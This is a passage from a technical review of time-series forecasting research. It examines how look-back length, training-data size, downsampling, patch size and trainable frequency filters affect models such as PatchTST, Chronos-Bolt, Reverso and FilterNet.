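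Training on about 65 randomly chosen Traffic sensors would distinguish between these explanations. This subset provides as many examples as all of Weather, with the same sampling interval and daily pattern as the full Traffic dataset. If downsampling helped with 65 sensors and hurt with all 862, with the same network, the amount of data would be the likely cause.

### The comparison within Weather

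The increase in the best input length within the Weather dataset is stronger evidence, because the sampling interval, the span of the window and the channels stay the same. Shi and colleagues also repeated their Weather experiments three times but ran the Traffic experiments only once.

A remaining weakness is that the smaller training sets come from the start of the training period instead of a random selection. The first tenth of Weather covers only 26 days, so a larger share also covers more seasons and ends closer to the test period. Either difference could change the best resolution.

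Shi and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of the training period the data come from. They trained the linear model NLinear on a tenth of the data, starting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the period. The average MSE stayed between 0.221 and 0.223, which suggests that the choice has little effect on the overall error. However, the test used full-resolution windows and a simpler model, and it left out the first tenth of the data. It also cannot show whether the best input length depends on the season.

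Regularisation could also explain part of the gain, since the paper lists two weight-decay values for gated networks but does not describe separate tuning for each input length.

### Look-back length and training data

For each dataset and model they tried, Shi and colleagues fixed the amount of training data and varied the window length. The error fell and then rose as the window grew, and with more training data, it began rising at a longer window. This matches the pattern in the Weather experiment, across more datasets and models, and supports the general idea that extra input helps more when there are more training examples. The evidence is weaker for fast variation in particular, because shortening a window does not remove it.

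Differences between datasets can outweigh this effect. The linear model did best with over 300 past values on ETTh1 but with fewer than 30 on Exchange. On ETTh1, it had only 11% of the training data, about 950 hours or 40 days. A 300-hour window plus a 192-hour forecast spans 492 hours, so each of the seven channels had fewer than two non-overlapping examples. The long window still helped, probably because ETTh1 has daily and weekly cycles that a short window cannot show. The amount of data may change the best window length within a dataset, but it does not reliably indicate which dataset needs a longer window.

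Shi and colleagues also measured how the error itself depends on the number of samples D. They fitted the curve

$$\text{loss}(D)=a+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

with constants a, b and β. According to a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, this curve described the results better than a pure power law, a logarithm or a quadratic in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the second term is the part that more data can remove. In these terms, downsampling should raise a and lower b, so any benefit would shrink as D grows. Fitting the curve separately for each input length would test this, but the paper fits it only to models with the full input.

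### What model size changed

According to the theory, enlarging a model should shorten the best window only once the model is large enough to overfit, and the experimental results matched this. On ETTh1, widening a network with a single hidden layer lowered its error and left the best window about the same. On ETTh1 and Weather, wider versions of ModernTCN did worse than narrower ones at some window lengths and had shorter best windows. On ETTm1, widening ModernTCN eventually stopped lowering the error and could raise it.

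If downsampling works like shortening the window, it should help large networks more than small ones when data are scarce. Shi and colleagues did not vary the network size in their downsampling experiment. Varying it would be useful because overfitting has other remedies, such as a narrower network, and downsampling would have to outperform those too.

### Later work on look-back length

*TimeFilter* takes up Shi and colleagues' advice to compare models at their best window lengths. It reports errors with L = 96 and again with the best of 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. These are the reductions in average MSE from choosing the longer window:

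| Model | Type | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Channel-independent | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| DLinear | Channel-independent | 9% | 26% | 31% |
| iTransformer | Channel-dependent | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| TimeFilter | Channel-dependent | 10% | 5% | 12% |

On Weather, which has 21 channels, channel-independent and channel-dependent models gained about equally. On Electricity and Traffic, which have 321 and 862 channels, the channel-independent models gained much more. Shi and colleagues' theory predicts this, because a channel-dependent model has fewer training examples and more directions to learn.

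*Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* found a similar difference after tuning the window length and other settings in 20 trials for each model, dataset and forecast horizon. Channel-independent models tended to do best with 336 or 720 steps, and did best with 96 in only 11% of cases. Channel-dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. However, the paper offers another explanation, that channel-dependent models can get information from other channels that channel-independent models must get from a longer window. The errors in *TimeFilter* are also consistent with this explanation. With 96 hours of Traffic, iTransformer had an error of 0.428 and PatchTST 0.555, so PatchTST had more room to improve with a longer window. Training a channel-independent model on fewer channels would help distinguish the two explanations.

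The same study compares data from the same electrical transformers at two resolutions. On the hourly ETT sets, models typically did best with about 96 steps, or four days. On the 15-minute sets, they did best with more than 336 steps, or over three and a half days. The best window covers roughly the same number of days at both resolutions, so the simplest explanation is that the models need a certain span of history, however many values it contains. The 15-minute sets have four times as many training rows, but the extra rows come from the same two years, so the larger number of steps may not be an effect of more data.

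Other studies agree that the best length varies between datasets but disagree about where it lies:

| Study | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* | PatchTST | Best at 336 steps on Weather and 48 on Exchange |
| *Beyond MSE* | Its own | Little gain beyond 336 steps on the hourly ETT sets |
| *LETS Forecast* | DeepEDM | Error typically rises beyond 512 steps on ETTh1, ETTm2 and Exchange |
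| *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* | RAFT | Lowest error at 720 steps, the longest tried, on all four ETT sets |

The PatchTST result from *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) fits Shi and colleagues' finding that Exchange needs only a short window, but the model in *LETS Forecast* (2025) gained from much longer windows on the same dataset. Results on ETTh1 are just as inconsistent. *Beyond MSE* (2025) found that gains leveled off at 336 steps. In *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the error barely changed between 96 and 336 steps (0.387 and 0.386), then fell to 0.367 at 720. RAFT, the model in that paper, is based on a linear model and searches the history for patches that resemble the present, so it may use a long window differently from a network that has to learn a coefficient for every step.

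*Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* explains why the best window length can depend on the model. Suppose a series repeats exactly every 100 steps. A linear model with a 100-step window can forecast it without error by copying the value from 100 steps earlier. With a three-step window, a nonlinear model might do better than the linear one, though neither would be perfect. Comparing both at three steps would then favour the nonlinear model, but comparing each at its best length would not.

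### A changing process as a rival explanation

*LETS Forecast* attributes the harm from long windows to distribution shift, meaning that the process changes over time, so old values no longer describe it. *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) similarly suggests that very long windows bring in less relevant history. It found that gains from longer windows levelled off and sometimes reversed slightly, although a window of 720 steps remained a good choice.

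If old values make forecasts worse because the process has changed, adding examples from the same period should not make those values useful. If the problem is too few examples, as Shi and colleagues argue, the best window should lengthen as examples are added. They observed this lengthening, which favours their explanation. But because they took the earliest part of the training period, adding data also moved the end of training closer to the test period and so reduced the shift. Their check on Weather found no sign that this mattered there. They did not report a similar check for Exchange or the ETT sets, where a changing process may matter more.

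Distribution shift also cannot easily explain gains from downsampling, because a downsampled window reaches as far into the past as the full one and its oldest values are just as outdated. The Weather experiment is therefore useful evidence that estimation error plays a role, despite its other limitations.

### Doubts about scaling

Li, Chen and Tang (2025) argue in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?* that larger models do not forecast better. They compare ten existing models with ALinear, which has two linear layers. Like DLinear, ALinear uses a moving average to split its 96-step input window into a slow trend and a faster remainder, then forecasts each separately. It differs from DLinear in adapting the width of the average to the forecast horizon and shrinking the faster part exponentially over the forecast. It has about 140,000 parameters when forecasting 720 steps.

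The ALinear paper reports that ALinear was the most accurate model in 71.4% of the settings and that adding layers to several larger models hardly improved them. It also claims an average improvement of 23.7% over the second-best model at a horizon of 960 steps, but its results table does not support that figure. ALinear's largest lead at that horizon is 13%, on Traffic, and it only ties with TimesNet on ETTh1. At 48 steps on Traffic, it ranks ninth of eleven models, with an MSE of 0.308 against 0.148 for TimesNet.

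The study varies model size but not the amount of training data, so it does not contradict Shi and colleagues. Their theory also says that a larger model need not help when data are scarce, and data may have been very scarce here. ALinear's error on ETTh1 at T = 96 is 0.058, far below the usual 0.37 or so, which suggests that each model was trained to forecast a single target channel. On Traffic, this would leave about 12,000 hours of training data from one sensor instead of 862. The fixed 96-step window also limits how much history larger models can use.

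ALinear is based on the assumption that fast variation is less useful in longer forecasts. The trained models only partly support this, since the faster component mattered less at longer horizons on Weather and Traffic but more on ETTm1 and ETTm2. In a test on Weather, removing the adaptive weighting raised the error by about 1% at 96 steps and 2% at 720. Removing the adaptive width of the moving average lowered the error at 720 steps from 0.868 to 0.843. The effect of shrinking the fast component of distant forecasts therefore seems to depend on the dataset and to be small, at least on Weather.

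Studies of pretrained forecasters, such as *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, examine scaling with far larger collections of data.

### Studies that vary the resolution

Researchers seldom vary resolution and data size separately. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* does, but it measures how far a learned wavelet filter moves during training. With the sampling interval fixed at 15 minutes, cutting ETTm2 to a quarter of its training rows reduced the movement from 0.059 to 0.036. Another test kept the number of rows at 8,640 and changed the interval from 15 minutes to an hour. The paper concludes that the number of rows determines how far the filter moves, whatever the resolution or the number of days covered.

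This is consistent with the view that a model needs many examples to learn how to treat fast variation. It does not show that this is why the forecasts improve, because ETTh1's filters moved relative to each other in much the same proportion as Electricity's, but only Electricity's forecasts improved. The method also helped on 15-minute ETT data but not on the matching hourly data. The paper attributes that gain to fluctuations that hourly sampling misses, but the 15-minute version also has four times as many rows.

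*RATSIFT* (2026) forecasts solar irradiance a day ahead in five-minute steps, using inputs sampled every 15, 30 or 60 minutes. It favours finer inputs because they carry more information about short-lived changes in sunlight, although they make training longer. This evidence is less relevant to forecasts of slow variation, because the forecast here has very fine time steps.

Finer data can also make a model look better than it is. In *The Granularity Paradox* (2026), models fitted daily training data closely, but how closely they fitted was unrelated to their accuracy on new data. Holt-Winters, a classical method that updates estimates of level, trend and season, did worst, with an R² of −151 on daily test data. Always predicting the average would score 0. Deep-learning models did much better at fine resolutions. A lack of examples may not be the main cause of the Holt-Winters failure, because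 the method feeds its own seasonal estimates back into later forecasts, which lets errors accumulate.

*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) gives a closer parallel to Shi and colleagues' argument, though it reduced detail in space instead of time. It forecast the activity of zebrafish neurons from video. With the input reduced fourfold, the mean absolute error was 0.0268, compared with 0.0273 at full resolution. The difference is only about 2%, but the paper calls it significant. The paper suggests that the full-resolution model did worse because its input was much larger while the number of training examples stayed the same. Training on more recordings would test this explanation. If it is right, the disadvantage of full resolution should shrink or disappear.

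## Patch size and sampling rate in pretrained forecasters

Many pretrained forecasters read their input in patches, and some downsample it before forecasting. They do so despite learning from far more data than the networks in the Weather and Traffic experiments, each of which was trained on one dataset with at most about ten million overlapping examples. *Reverso*, which introduces a small pretrained model, uses about 4.5 million series containing 230 billion values. At that scale, coarse input should do little to reduce estimation error, so its use must have other explanations. Part of the explanation is limited computation and context, and part is a bias toward slow variation that models acquire from their training data, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

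### Models with and without patches

Amazon's forecasters Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are useful to compare because they share a Transformer design and have similar sizes and training data. Chronos turns each value into one token by sorting scaled values into 4,096 bins, then predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Chronos-Bolt uses one token for each patch of 16 values, so a context of 512 steps takes 32 tokens instead of 512, and attention needs far less computation.

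GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, scores models by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which compares a model's absolute error with that of a forecast that repeats the last cycle. *Reverso* lists errors of 0.822 for Chronos-Bolt, which has 48 million parameters, and 0.876 for Chronos, which has 200 million. Among newer models, accuracy doesn't require patches. The Reverso model reads single values and scores 0.706 with 2.6 million parameters, while PatchTST-FM, a patch-based Transformer with 260 million, scores 0.707. Reading single values is practical for Reverso because it replaces most attention with convolutions and recurrent layers, whose computation grows much more slowly with the length of the input.

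Reverso takes the latest 2,048 values at full resolution and adds coarser samples of a longer history: every second value of the latest 4,096, every fourth of the latest 8,192 and every eighth of the latest 16,384. Without the coarse inputs, its error at long horizons rose from 0.741 to 0.749. In the smallest model, with 200,000 parameters, it rose from 0.766 to 0.783. These results provide little evidence on whether recent detail is useful, because the coarse inputs extend the history without removing any of that detail. The overall gain for the largest model, from 0.711 to 0.706, is doubtful because four repeated training runs of the complete model scored between 0.710 and 0.713.

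### A theorem about patch embeddings

Annan Yu, Danielle Maddix and colleagues studied patch size more directly in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. They begin with the small network that turns a patch x of k values into a token:

$$\phi(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their theorem compares two collections of n patches. In one, every patch contains only frequencies from the same narrow band, ω frequencies wide. In the other, each patch has its own band, and no two bands overlap.

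The theorem measures how many directions the tokens occupy. If Φ is the matrix whose columns are the tokens, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions, largest first), the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is close to 1 when one direction dominates and equals n when all n directions are equally strong. (The published definition omits the squares, but the proof uses them.) For patches from a single band, it is at most a constant times ω, regardless of the number of patches. For patches from separate bands, it grows in proportion to n if the network's weights are random. This means patches with similar frequencies share a few directions in the model's internal space, while patches with different frequencies get nearly perpendicular directions.

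The proof uses the fact that a Fourier transform rotates the space of possible patches without changing lengths or angles. Patches from separate bands are therefore perpendicular before the network processes them, and patches from one band span at most ω dimensions. Random weights roughly preserve both properties. Yu and colleagues also simulated random networks with 64-value patches and bands of two frequencies. When the patches came from separate bands, every singular value was at least half the largest.

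The theorem does not favour slow waves, and the embedding it describes need not lose any detail. The embedding separates frequencies, so later layers can treat them differently. A patch of one value has no frequency to separate. The second half of the theorem assumes random weights, but Yu and colleagues found that slow and fast patches map to nearly perpendicular directions in trained models too.

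### Slow and fast waves in Chronos-Bolt

To see which frequencies a trained model uses, Yu and colleagues pretrained a version of Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1 and compared it with the version that uses 16. They gave the models sums of a slow wave and a fast one, such as sin(8t) + sin(117t), at several frequencies, and measured the forecast error for each wave separately. The model with a patch size of 16 predicted the slow waves but largely missed the fast ones.

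The fast wave disappears in the attention layers. The first layer's attention scores (before normalisation) were far larger when the context contained only the slow wave than when it contained only the fast one. When the context contained both, the scores followed the slow wave, so attention mixed patches in which the fast wave was at different phases.

In snapshots taken between 100 and 10,000 training steps, the attention weights come to favour the slow directions. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because slow components dominate the structure of many series, while fast ones look more irregular. If so, the model has learned a preference that suits its training data on average and applies it even to series for which it is wrong. Estimation error, by contrast, should shrink as the training collection grows.

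As described earlier, the model forecast sin(128t) well, an exception to this preference, because that wave repeats exactly with each cycle of sin(8t). There may be a second reason. If these numbers count cycles in the 512-step context, sin(128t) has a period of exactly four steps and looks identical in every 16-step patch, while sin(117t) has a period of about 4.4 steps and looks different from one patch to the next. Testing the model on sin(120t) would distinguish the two explanations, because that wave repeats with each cycle of sin(8t) but not with each patch.

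Yu and colleagues relate their result to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn low frequencies first, which Rahaman and colleagues described in 2019. The connection is loose, because Rahaman and colleagues use frequency to mean how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how rapidly a series changes over time. Copying yesterday's values into tomorrow's forecast is a simple function of the input, even if those values contain sharp peaks. Spectral bias also cannot explain why the two versions of Chronos-Bolt differ, since both are neural networks with the same basic design.

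A preference for slow variation can arise even without patches. Reverso reads every value, yet the shortest period among the filters in its first convolution layer was 98 steps. The third convolution layer had filters with periods as short as four steps, so the model evidently processes slow patterns first but keeps enough detail to use fast ones later.

### Noise and outliers

Suppressing fast variation helps when that variation is noise. Yu and colleagues added random outliers to a sine wave and repeated the test 30 times. The model with a patch size of 1 had lower error than the model with a patch size of 16 when there were no outliers, but higher error once enough outliers were added. Larger patches also gave a cleaner forecast when the context was a sine wave with strong random noise.

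The tradeoff in choosing a patch size resembles the bias-variance tradeoff, but it depends on the noise in the window being forecast instead of the amount of training data. Someone who trains a model on one dataset can choose a patch size that suits that dataset. A pretrained forecaster uses the same patch size for clean and noisy series, so the choice is a compromise between them.

In another test, slow and fast waves alternated in the context instead of overlapping. When the single-value model forecast a slow stretch, some of the fast oscillation appeared in the forecast. This happened much less with the patch-based model, because each patch attended mainly to patches from waves of the same speed. Patching helped by making fast variation easier to recognise, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that patches make local shape easier to extract.

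All of these contexts are artificial, so they show the strengths of each patch size but not how often each works better on real series. Comparing the two versions of Chronos-Bolt on GIFT-Eval, with everything else equal, would show that better.

### Patches out of step with a cycle

Patches can also obscure a repeating pattern if its period is not a multiple of the patch length. For example, if hourly data has a daily cycle and is split into non-overlapping patches of 16 values, successive patches might start at midnight, 16:00, 08:00 and then midnight again. Patches therefore cover the same hours of the day only every 48 hours, and those in between cut the daily pattern at different points.

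When a pattern repeats every p steps and is split into patches of length k, identical patches recur only at multiples of the least common multiple of p and k. For a weekly cycle of 168 hours and patches of 16, that is every 336 hours, or two weeks. With the same patch length, a period of 25 steps gives 400 steps, so the latest patch in a 512-step context has only one exact counterpart.

Yu and colleagues call this distortion aliasing, but it is milder than the aliasing caused by skipping values, because the model still receives every value and can learn that differently cut pieces belong to the same pattern. A model with single-value tokens does not have to learn this, since it can compare any two moments directly.

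Yu and colleagues measured the effect on more than 10,000 series from Chronos's training data. For the last 64 values of each series, they searched for the most similar earlier stretch that began at a patch boundary. The best match became weaker as patches grew longer. It could not have become stronger, because stretches starting at every sixteenth step are a subset of those starting at every step. The test therefore measures how much similarity is lost, but not how much the loss affects forecasts.

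Besides patching, a special token causes such distortion in Chronos-Bolt. The model adds this token to its context to collect information about the whole series. Even with a patch size of 1, the token wrote large values into other positions and disrupted their periodic pattern. The pattern was much clearer when Yu and colleagues prevented this.

### Chaotic systems and the original Chronos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until paths that began close together no longer resemble each other. Zhang and Gilpin found in 2025 that the original Chronos forecast such systems better than Chronos-Bolt and other pretrained models, although it is weaker on standard benchmarks. Chronos gives each value its own token, which might help because fast components influence a chaotic path. But it also differs from Chronos-Bolt in its embeddings and training loss, and both differences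 matter.

Chronos learns a separate vector for each of its 4,096 bins, so even neighbouring values can have clearly different vectors. Its attention concentrates on a few close matches, which encourages parroting, where the model finds an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and copies what came next. Chronos-Bolt's continuous embedding gives similar values similar vectors and spreads attention more widely. Yu and colleagues tested Chronos against a version of Chronos-Bolt that also reads one value at a time, using a context that repeated a stretch of a chaotic series. Chronos had a MASE of 0.16 and Chronos-Bolt 0.74, a gap that patch size cannot explain.

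Parroting can also produce wrong forecasts. In one test, the context was a sine wave whose amplitude first grew and then shrank. Chronos matched the latest values to the beginning of the series and forecast growth, while Chronos-Bolt correctly continued the decline.

The training loss affects how much variation remains in an uncertain forecast. Chronos-Bolt learns quantiles with an absolute-error loss, which pulls its central forecast towards the median of the possible outcomes. Training on squared error, as in Google's TimesFM, pulls the forecast towards their mean. Chronos learns a probability for each bin and can forecast one likely outcome. When a series jumped at random between 0 and 1, Chronos forecast one of those two values, whereas TimesFM forecast a value near 0.5.

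For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, this made Chronos's forecasts look much more like the real series, but their point errors were not much lower. As with the unpredictable waves discussed earlier, the forecast with the most realistic detail does not necessarily have the lowest squared error.

The embedding also affects small-amplitude detail, whether it varies slowly or quickly. On 15 real datasets, Yu and colleagues shrank the values in the second half of each context by a factor of 40, then scaled the forecast back up before scoring it. The error rose by 56% for Chronos and by 168% for Chronos-Bolt. A pretrained model can therefore lose detail for reasons unrelated to patches or frequency.

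### Reverso's rule for downsampling at prediction time

Reverso reads at most 2,048 values at full resolution. If a cycle is longer than that, the model never sees a complete one at that resolution. *Reverso* therefore adds a step at prediction time that thins the input when it finds a long, dominant cycle:

1. A Fourier transform gives the amplitude of each frequency in the series.
2. The rule accepts the strongest frequency as a season if its amplitude is at least twice that of the second strongest, at least as large as the zero-frequency component, and at least four standard deviations above the average amplitude.
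3. With S as the length of the season in steps, the rule computes the stride

$$\left\lfloor\frac{8S}{2048}\right\rfloor$$

4. If the stride is 2 or more, the model receives only every value that falls on it, such as every fifteenth for a stride of 15.
5. The model forecasts correspondingly fewer steps, and linear interpolation fills in the rest.

Suppose the season lasts 4,000 steps and the task is to forecast the next 720. The stride is 15, so the 2,048 retained values span 30,720 steps, or 7.7 seasons. The stated aim is at least eight full periods, but rounding the stride down usually leaves slightly fewer. At this stride, the model forecasts 48 values instead of 720.

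The rule applies only to seasons of at least 512 steps. For a daily cycle, this means data sampled more often than every three minutes:

| Sampling interval | Steps per day | Stride | Days covered without the rule | Days covered with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | none | 85 | 85 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | none | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 33 | 0.2 | 7.8 |

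It would leave the daily cycles of ETT, Weather, Electricity and Traffic untouched.

On GIFT-Eval, the rule lowered the overall error from 0.719 to 0.706. This drop is about ten times the standard deviation between training runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. Error on the short-horizon tasks was 0.696 with or without the rule, so the whole gain came from the 42 medium- and long-horizon tasks, where the published averages imply that error fell by about 4%. A few datasets probably account for most of the gain, since few series have a dominant season of 512 steps or more.

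The rule also accounts for Reverso's lead over PatchTST-FM at longer horizons. Reverso scored 0.699 on medium horizons and 0.741 on long ones, against 0.722 and 0.745 for PatchTST-FM. Without the rule, Reverso would average about 0.75 over the two, worse than PatchTST-FM's 0.73.

*Reverso* attributes the gain to the longer history that fits into the context, but the shorter forecasts may also contribute. The model predicts 48 values at a time and feeds them back as input to predict further ahead. In the example above, it needs 15 rounds at full resolution but only one after thinning, so errors have less opportunity to accumulate. Forecasting at full resolution from the same long history would separate the two effects but would require a model with a much longer context.

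The rule does not apply to short horizons. A 48-step forecast at a stride of 15 would consist of four values joined by straight lines. It covers only a small part of a 4,000-step season, so knowing the rest of the season adds little, but the lost resolution affects every step.

The stride given by *Reverso*'s rule varied widely between series, so *Reverso* averages it over all series in a dataset with the same sampling interval, which someone with a single series can't do. The rule also skips values without filtering them first, which risks aliasing. FlowState, another pretrained model, rescales its input by comparing the data's season length with a reference length, but it needs the season length as an input.

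Thinning also harms a pretrained model more than one trained on the series. A model trained on Traffic has already learned the shape of the rush hour from its training targets, but a pretrained forecaster not trained on that series must infer the shape from its context. Reverso interpolates its forecasts between the retained steps, so they cannot contain sharp peaks there. The rule is therefore best suited to long, smooth seasons, and its success does not show that fast variation is useless.

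### A scaling law that counts time steps

*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, from October 2026, measures how much a longer context helps pretrained models. It covers 21 models on 23 forecasting tasks, with contexts of 128 to 8,192 steps. With R as the error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, N as the number of active parameters in millions, L as the context length and T as the horizon, the fitted law is

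$$\log R=0.966+0.043\log T-0.362\log L-0.0018\log N\log L+0.022(\log L)^2$$

The squared term makes the benefit of extra context fade. For a model with 200 million parameters, the formula implies these changes:

| Context lengthened from | to | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | −5.4% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | −3.3% |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | −1.2% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | +0.9% |

The best context for this model is about 4,300 steps. It grows slowly with model size, from about 3,700 steps at 4 million parameters to 4,800 at 2.5 billion. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' theory for the case where training data are plentiful and model size is the main limit. The law's predictions differ from the measured errors by 10% on average, so the exact best context is uncertain.

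The law contains no term for patch size or sampling interval. It treats 4,300 hourly values, which cover six months, like 4,300 five-minute values, which cover 15 days. It also cannot predict the effect of downsampling, because the experiments shortened the context by removing the oldest values, not by thinning it. The data could still help to answer the question, since eight of the datasets appear at two sampling intervals, including those from both ETT transformers at 15 minutes and one hour. If the best context covered the same number of days at both intervals, span would matter more than the number of values, as the earlier results on the ETT sets suggest. Thinning would then be a way to cover the best span with less computation.

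*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* provides further evidence that pretrained models need their context partly to learn how a series behaves. It tested TimesFM 2.5 with contexts of 96 and 512 steps, before and after further training on each task. Using 96 steps instead of 512 raised the error by 0.24 before that training, but by only 0.08 after it. A model that has already learned a series needs less history to forecast it, so a patch size or stride that suits a pretrained model may no longer be the best after further training.

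## Models that learn which frequencies to keep

FITS, downsampling and fixed patches all set the resolution before training begins. Several newer models instead adapt it to the data, either by multiplying each frequency by a trainable weight or by varying patch length with the content of the window. Such a model could in principle keep the harmonics that make a rush-hour peak sharp and suppress the noise between them, which a cutoff cannot do. However, it has to learn from the training data which frequencies are signal and which are noise.

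### A trainable filter step by step

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2024), in *FilterNet*, built a forecaster around such a filter. Its simpler version, PaiFilter, works as follows:

1. It applies instance normalisation to the window.
2. A Fourier transform turns the L values into coefficients $X_k$.
3. The filter multiplies each coefficient by a trainable complex weight, giving $Y_k=H_kX_k$.
4. An inverse transform turns the result back into L values.
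5. A small feed-forward network maps these to the T forecast values, and the model restores the mean and scale.

A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, a weight of 0 removes it, and other values resize it or shift it in time. The filter in FITS is the special case where every weight is 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it. All channels share one filter, which consists of about as many numbers as the window has steps. With L = T = 96 and 256 hidden units, the network that follows the filter has 49,152 weights.

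The filter does not let the model represent anything new, because steps 2 to 4 and the network's first layer are all linear and could merge into a single linear layer. Removing the filter still raised the error on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Electricity, so its benefit must come from how it changes training.

A second version, TexFilter, computes its weights from the window, so it can treat a noisy window differently from a clean one. With L = T = 96, PaiFilter did slightly better on ETTh1 (0.375 against 0.382), but TexFilter did much better on Electricity (0.147 against 0.176) and Traffic (0.430 against 0.506). These results are consistent with the more flexible filter needing more data. But TexFilter also begins with a dense layer that mixes all the frequencies, which may explain part of its advantage.

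Yi and colleagues conclude from a comparison with FITS that a filter open to all frequencies works better than a low-pass one. PaiFilter does have lower errors at T = 96, but their table contains a better control in RLinear, a linear model without a filter:

| Dataset, L = T = 96 | PaiFilter | FITS | RLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.506 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| Electricity | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
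| ETTm1 | 0.318 | 0.355 | 0.355 |

RLinear uses the whole spectrum and scores almost the same as FITS on these datasets. PaiFilter's advantage here is therefore more likely to come from its nonlinear network than from the frequencies that FITS deletes.

### Whether training produces low-pass filters

Yi and colleagues plotted the learned weights and found non-zero values across the whole spectrum, so training does not usually produce a low-pass filter. On Electricity with L = 336, the largest values were at low and middle frequencies, which they give as a reason low-pass models can also do well. On Traffic, the main patterns were at low frequencies.

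These plots are weak evidence about which frequencies are useful. If the filter halves a component, the next layer can double the corresponding weights and leave the forecast unchanged. Training therefore puts little pressure on the filter to move far from its initial weights, which are random and so nonzero at every frequency. Only a filter weight very close to zero would show that the model had discarded a frequency.

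Minimising squared error on the training set also doesn't favour deleting a noisy band. A model can give any component zero weight, so keeping an extra one cannot raise the lowest achievable training error and may lower it, even if the component is pure noise. Researchers can choose the cutoff in FITS by its error on validation data, which penalises fitting noise. With a trainable filter, validation error affects what is removed only through early stopping and the choice of settings.

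### The three-wave test

Yi and colleagues generated a signal from one slow, one medium and one fast wave to show that Transformers neglect part of the spectrum. iTransformer, then among the most accurate forecasters, had an MSE of 0.11, compared with 0.000027 for FilterNet.

The gap is striking, but the task is unusually easy for a model that can copy and combine past values. A single wave that advances by an angle ω at each step satisfies

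$$x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t-x_{t-1}$$

so two past values determine the next one exactly. For a sum of three waves, six past values are enough, and a linear model could forecast it perfectly.

The test also provides little evidence about attention. iTransformer treats each whole channel as one token, so its attention works only between channels. If the signal was a single series, its only token could attend only to itself. In that case, attention cannot have smoothed away the fast wave, and the failure must have had another cause, such as the way the network trained.

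### Filters inside Transformers

Dayag, Tran and Xin (2025), in *Filter then Attend*, put a trainable filter in front of the attention layers of three existing Transformers: PatchTST, iTransformer and Leddam, which separates trend from seasonal variation with a learned convolution. In the 2026 conference version, Dayag and colleagues put the cost at 1,000 to 2,000 parameters. The table gives the average MSE over four horizons without and with the filter, with L = 96 except for PatchTST on Traffic, where L = 336:

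| Dataset | PatchTST | iTransformer | Leddam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.208 → 0.180 | 0.178 → 0.173 | 0.169 → 0.168 |
| ETTh1 | 0.469 → 0.428 | 0.454 → 0.452 | 0.431 → 0.436 |
| Exchange | 0.367 → 0.358 | 0.360 → 0.327 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Weather | 0.259 → 0.244 | 0.258 → 0.256 | 0.242 → 0.241 |
| Traffic | 0.396 → 0.396 | 0.428 → 0.424 | 0.467 → 0.448 |

PatchTST improved the most, but according to the preprint its filter block also contained a feed-forward network, which the other two models lacked. Its gains also shrink with a longer window. With L = 336, the preprint reports errors of 0.161 for the filtered PatchTST and 0.162 for the original on Electricity, and 0.225 and 0.229 on Weather.

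The filtered models are often smaller. For Electricity, the filtered PatchTST has 0.6 million parameters, compared with 3.7 million in the original, because Dayag and colleagues used narrower tokens. They did not report an unfiltered PatchTST with equally narrow tokens, so the reduction may not depend on the filter.

Dayag and colleagues repeated the three-wave test and got similar results. iTransformer's MSE was 0.10 without the filter and 0.00026 with it. The filter amplified middle and high frequencies most, so Dayag and colleagues describe it as close to a high-pass filter that counteracts the smoothing in attention.

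The filter acts after the embedding layer, so those frequencies describe the embedding vector rather than the series. In iTransformer, the embedding layer turns the window into a vector whose entries have no natural order. A "high frequency" there means that neighbouring entries differ, and reordering the entries would change the spectrum without changing the information in the vector.

In the preprint, Dayag and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering the series more directly, by moving the filter in front of the embedding so that it acts on the series itself. On Electricity with T = 720, this raised the filtered iTransformer's error from 0.208 to 0.225, the same as without a filter. At least in this case, learning which frequencies of the input to keep brought no benefit, and the gain came from an extra operation on the tokens.

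### Dualformer and the loss of detail between layers

Bai and Kawahara (2026) argue in *Dualformer* that Transformers weaken fast components layer by layer. They draw on earlier theoretical work showing that attention preserves what tokens share and shrinks their differences, because it averages over them.

Suppose that tokens alternate between one unit above and one unit below a constant level, and that each token's attention weights put 60% on tokens on the same side of the level and 40% on the others. An attention layer then leaves the level unchanged but shrinks the alternation to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units, and a second such layer shrinks it to 0.04. Bai and Kawahara add that slow components usually have more energy and so dominate the attention scores, which makes the imbalance grow with depth.

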